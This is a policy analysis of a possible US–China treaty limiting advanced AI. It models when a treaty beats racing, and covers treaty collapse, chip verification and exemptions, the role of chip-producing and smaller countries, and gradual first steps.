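Suppose that whoever wins the race keeps everything. Give the whole future value of advanced AI a value of 1. In an unrestrained race, the leader wins with probability p and the loser gets nothing. With probability x, there is no winner, because AI escapes human control and both get nothing. A treaty lowers that risk to y and divides the value between them. It is better for the leader than racing if the leader's share is at least

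p(1 − x)/(1 − y)

and better for the follower if its share is at least

(1 − p)(1 − x)/(1 − y)

These minimum shares add up to (1 − x)/(1 − y), which is less than 1 whenever the treaty makes catastrophe less likely. In that case, some division suits both states, even though the winner of a race would take everything. If p is 80 percent, x is 20 percent and y is 5 percent, the leader needs 67 percent of the value and the follower 17 percent, which leaves 16 percent to bargain over.

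But the two governments may disagree about these probabilities. If the leader puts its own chance of winning at 90 percent and the follower puts its own at 40 percent, they need shares of 76 and 34 percent, which add up to more than 100. If the leader thinks racing is no more dangerous than the treaty, it has nothing to gain from signing.

A treaty might also collapse. Friedman cites the AI Futures Project's estimate of a roughly 48 percent chance that its agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Let b be the probability of collapse, and p′ the leader's chance of winning the race that follows. If the old risk x returns with the race, the leader's minimum share of the value while the treaty lasts is

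(1 − x)(p − bp′) / [(1 − b)(1 − y)]

With b at 48 percent and the other values as before, the minimum shares are:

| Leader's chance of winning after a collapse | Least the leader would accept | Least the follower would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, as before the treaty | 67% | 17% |
| 65%, follower has partly caught up | 79% | 5% |
| 50%, follower has drawn level | 91% | Nothing |

In the bottom row, the leader would sign only if promised 91 percent of the benefits. The follower would still gain, because it would enter a new race with an even chance of winning. But once the follower had caught up, it would have little reason to keep handing over that share, and the leader can foresee this when deciding whether to sign. Friedman's objection is strongest here, because Washington would accept catch-up only in return for a promise that Beijing could not credibly make.

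A treaty would avoid the problem if its failure returned both states to their starting positions, and Plan A includes a provision for this. Kokotajlo wants data centers built after the deal to be destroyed if it breaks down, so that neither side races with more chips than it had before. By Friedman's account, the plan puts American data centers in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival state could reach them. He warns that having them within reach might tempt a state to strike during a false alarm. Destroying chips would also not erase what Chinese engineers had learned from years of published American research, so the middle row of the table probably describes Plan A more realistically than the top row.

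Fair terms are hardest to set if even the slightest lead is decisive. A state 5 percent ahead when the treaty collapsed would then almost certainly win, but no inspector could measure capabilities precisely enough to tell either government whether it would be ahead. Changing the quotas would not help. The only terms likely to suit both states would keep breakout times long, so that whichever was behind could still respond. A lead of a few months might not matter much under a low ceiling with few usable chips, but it might with millions of chips running.

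### Advantages that a quota does not remove

Control of the chip supply gives the United States leverage that China lacks. According to an analysis Anthropic cites, Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Washington could agree to an equal ceiling and then keep China below it by refusing export licenses for chips. To prevent this, a treaty could guarantee deliveries up to the ceiling as long as inspectors found no violation. Both governments could audit the chip factories, as they do in Plan A.

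But a guarantee works only if China trusts the United States to keep it, and the United States would worry that it could not take back chips it had already delivered. Smaller deliveries every few months would limit what either side could lose at once. China also has some leverage, because it leads in electrical transformers and other equipment that data centers need.

Verifying the same percentage of each state's chips would also favor the state with more chips. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project expects verification to account for 98.5 percent of existing chips. If each state hid the remaining 1.5 percent of its stock, China would have 16,800 hidden H100-equivalents and the United States 212,000. At 40 percent utilization, the American chips would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 14 days and the Chinese chips in 172. To give both states equal assurance, the treaty would have to limit the number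 of missing chips rather than the percentage. To get its missing chips down to 16,800, the United States would have to account for almost 99.9 percent of its stock, which may be more than any inspectorate can manage.

As with a registry of sites, Washington would probably gain more non-public information than Beijing from identical inspections, but American developers would have more valuable methods to lose. Reciprocal inspection would be fairer if each side sought the same level of confidence instead of making the same number of visits. Even so, China would have to open up more than it is used to, and the United States would have to expose more commercial secrets.

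Chinese and American law on AI inspections may be closer than the two countries' politics suggest. Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that Chinese regulators can already inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services. But Chinese law gives outside evaluators no right to stay inside a laboratory while it develops a model. American law doesn't either, although Amodei has proposed it. A treaty that required resident inspectors would therefore impose a new obligation on both governments.

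Military exemptions could undo much of this. Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons, so both armed forces would probably demand that some of their chips be exempt from inspection. If each state could exempt 5 percent of its stock, the United States would have 707,000 uninspected H100-equivalents and China would have 56,000. The American chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about four days, while the Chinese chips would take 52 days.

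Giving each state the same number of exempt chips would be fairer, and limiting how many could work together would make them less useful for training. But checking how the chips are connected would require some access to military sites. The line between military and civilian AI is also unclear because, according to Anthropic, the Chinese armed forces already buy commercial systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

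Much of the inspection equipment may come from American teams, because American organizations fund much of the research. The best precedent for sharing the work is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* credits the experiment with helping to advance arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they could not agree on how to measure the size of an explosion. In August 1988, Soviet scientists took measurements at an American test in Nevada. A month later, American scientists did the same at a Soviet test in Kazakhstan. Both states ratified the 1974 treaty in 1990.

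Amodo presents the same experiment as a model for AI. American and Chinese engineers could each install their own network taps on a small cluster in the other's country, run an agreed set of jobs that includes some violations, and compare the results. Each side would see how well the other's equipment worked without having to adopt it.

The comparison with nuclear testing is limited because two instruments can independently measure the size of an explosion, while the purpose of a training program may be open to interpretation. Joint development would also teach each side's engineers the weak points of the other side's equipment. It seems most promising for simple parts that both sides can examine, such as the optical splitters in Cankaya's design.

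### States with few chips

A treaty between two powers would also bind countries that had little part in writing it. Scher and colleagues propose a draft that at first gives only the two powers seats on its council. They expect other states to join once those states understand the risks, and would offer them security benefits and access to AI infrastructure, or impose sanctions if necessary. In Plan A, other countries follow the rules as something close to nonvoting observers. In return, they get access to the models, data centers on their territory and a share of the wealth that AI creates. Alexander calls this a nice gesture because he thinks no other country could do much with AI anyway.

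Friedman points out that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands, the European Union and the cloud companies have interests and leverage of their own. Inspectors cannot count chips at a factory without the host government's permission. Taiwan would be the most difficult case, because China claims the island and the verification plan needs Chinese auditors to help check the chip factories there. The Taiwanese government could reasonably demand security guarantees first, and Beijing would be unlikely to agree to them. Auditors from a third country might be acceptable to everyone, though China would then depend on their reports.

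For a country with few chips, the kind of limit matters more than whether it looks fair. A freeze on hardware would make its disadvantage permanent. A low ceiling on each training run would hurt it much less. If the ceiling were 10²⁴ FLOP, a country with 20,000 H100-equivalents could complete the largest legal run in about a day and a half. But a low ceiling would also prevent mid-sized countries from building frontier models together, which Oxford Martin AIGI argues they can do and need to do for their sovereignty and security.

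The American export framework described in Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* capped chip sales to a middle tier of countries and required big American cloud companies to keep at least half their computing power at home. Washington dropped the rule in May 2025, but the governments whose quotas it had set have good reason to want a say in the next one.

Shared benefits would make a treaty more attractive to states other than the United States and China. But a country that depends on a foreign model can lose access if the owner withdraws it. Hosting the data center helps, because the host then has something to withhold in return. A vote would help more, but Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes disagreement between the United States and China over the role of the United Nations and similar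 bodies in AI governance. The two powers might accept a narrower arrangement in which they alone set the limits on AI, other members vote on how to distribute the benefits, and chip-producing countries can veto inspection procedures in their own factories.

### Starting with smaller obligations

The clearest agreement across the two countries is on methods. Shih and colleagues, a group of Chinese, American and other researchers, published a joint paper on verification in November 2026. They group the methods into three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and discuss how to do verification research that both sides can trust. They say that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding mutually acceptable arrangements will take more testing and the involvement of public authorities and industry.

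Dong makes a similar argument in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University. She wants developers to keep records that reveal any tampering, and points out that cryptography can prove that something happened without exposing a model's weights or data. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing in September that China and the United States "should go ahead and build up" their dialogue on AI. These statements do not commit Beijing to a limit, but they suggest that Chinese experts would help test equipment.

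The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks binding agreements with real force are probably not possible now, and recommends that the two countries advance AI safety on parallel tracks instead. Parallel steps avoid the argument about ratios because neither side gives anything up in exchange for the other's promise, but this also means either side can stop at any time. These steps could include the domestic reporting systems that any later treaty would need.

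The two states could first commit to exchanging the taps described above, on clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents. That would use 0.07 percent of the American stock and 0.9 percent of the Chinese stock, a small burden for either. The trial would show whether the equipment worked in a rival's data center, though it would reveal little about hidden clusters. Friedman's list of features for a credible agreement fits the later stages. It includes limited inspections, concessions that a state can reverse, outside help with disputes, and domestic laws that can survive a change of leaders.

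Limits on hardware could begin by allowing both countries equal additions instead of requiring cuts. If each country added 500,000 H100-equivalents a year, the United States would keep every chip it had, and the ratio of American to Chinese computing power would fall from 12.6 to 1 at the start to 9 to 1 after a year, 4.6 to 1 after five and 3.1 to 1 after ten. China could supply nearly all of its additions if Huawei kept producing chips at its late-2025 rate. The United States would have time to leave the treaty if it found that China was cheating or catching up faster than expected. But it would have to give up most of its planned growth from the first year. A larger allowance would be easier for American companies to accept, but China could not use all of it without imported chips.

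Plan A sets a ceiling that both countries raise together, partly because without one, a difference in growth rates can leave one economy much larger than the other. Alexander gives the example of two economies that start equal, with one growing 150 percent a year and the other 100 percent. After ten years, the faster one is nine times as large. Giving both countries equal permission to grow does not prevent this, because one may be able to use more of it than the other. The parties would therefore need to review actual growth as well as the permitted amount.

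An AI treaty would also need terms for withdrawal. The Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice, and since a battleship took longer than that to build, the other powers had time to respond. A state could use its declared AI chips to break out of a treaty's limits in a month or less. A long notice period would protect the remaining party only if inspections continued until the period ended, and a state leaving to race ahead would have a strong reason to end them early.
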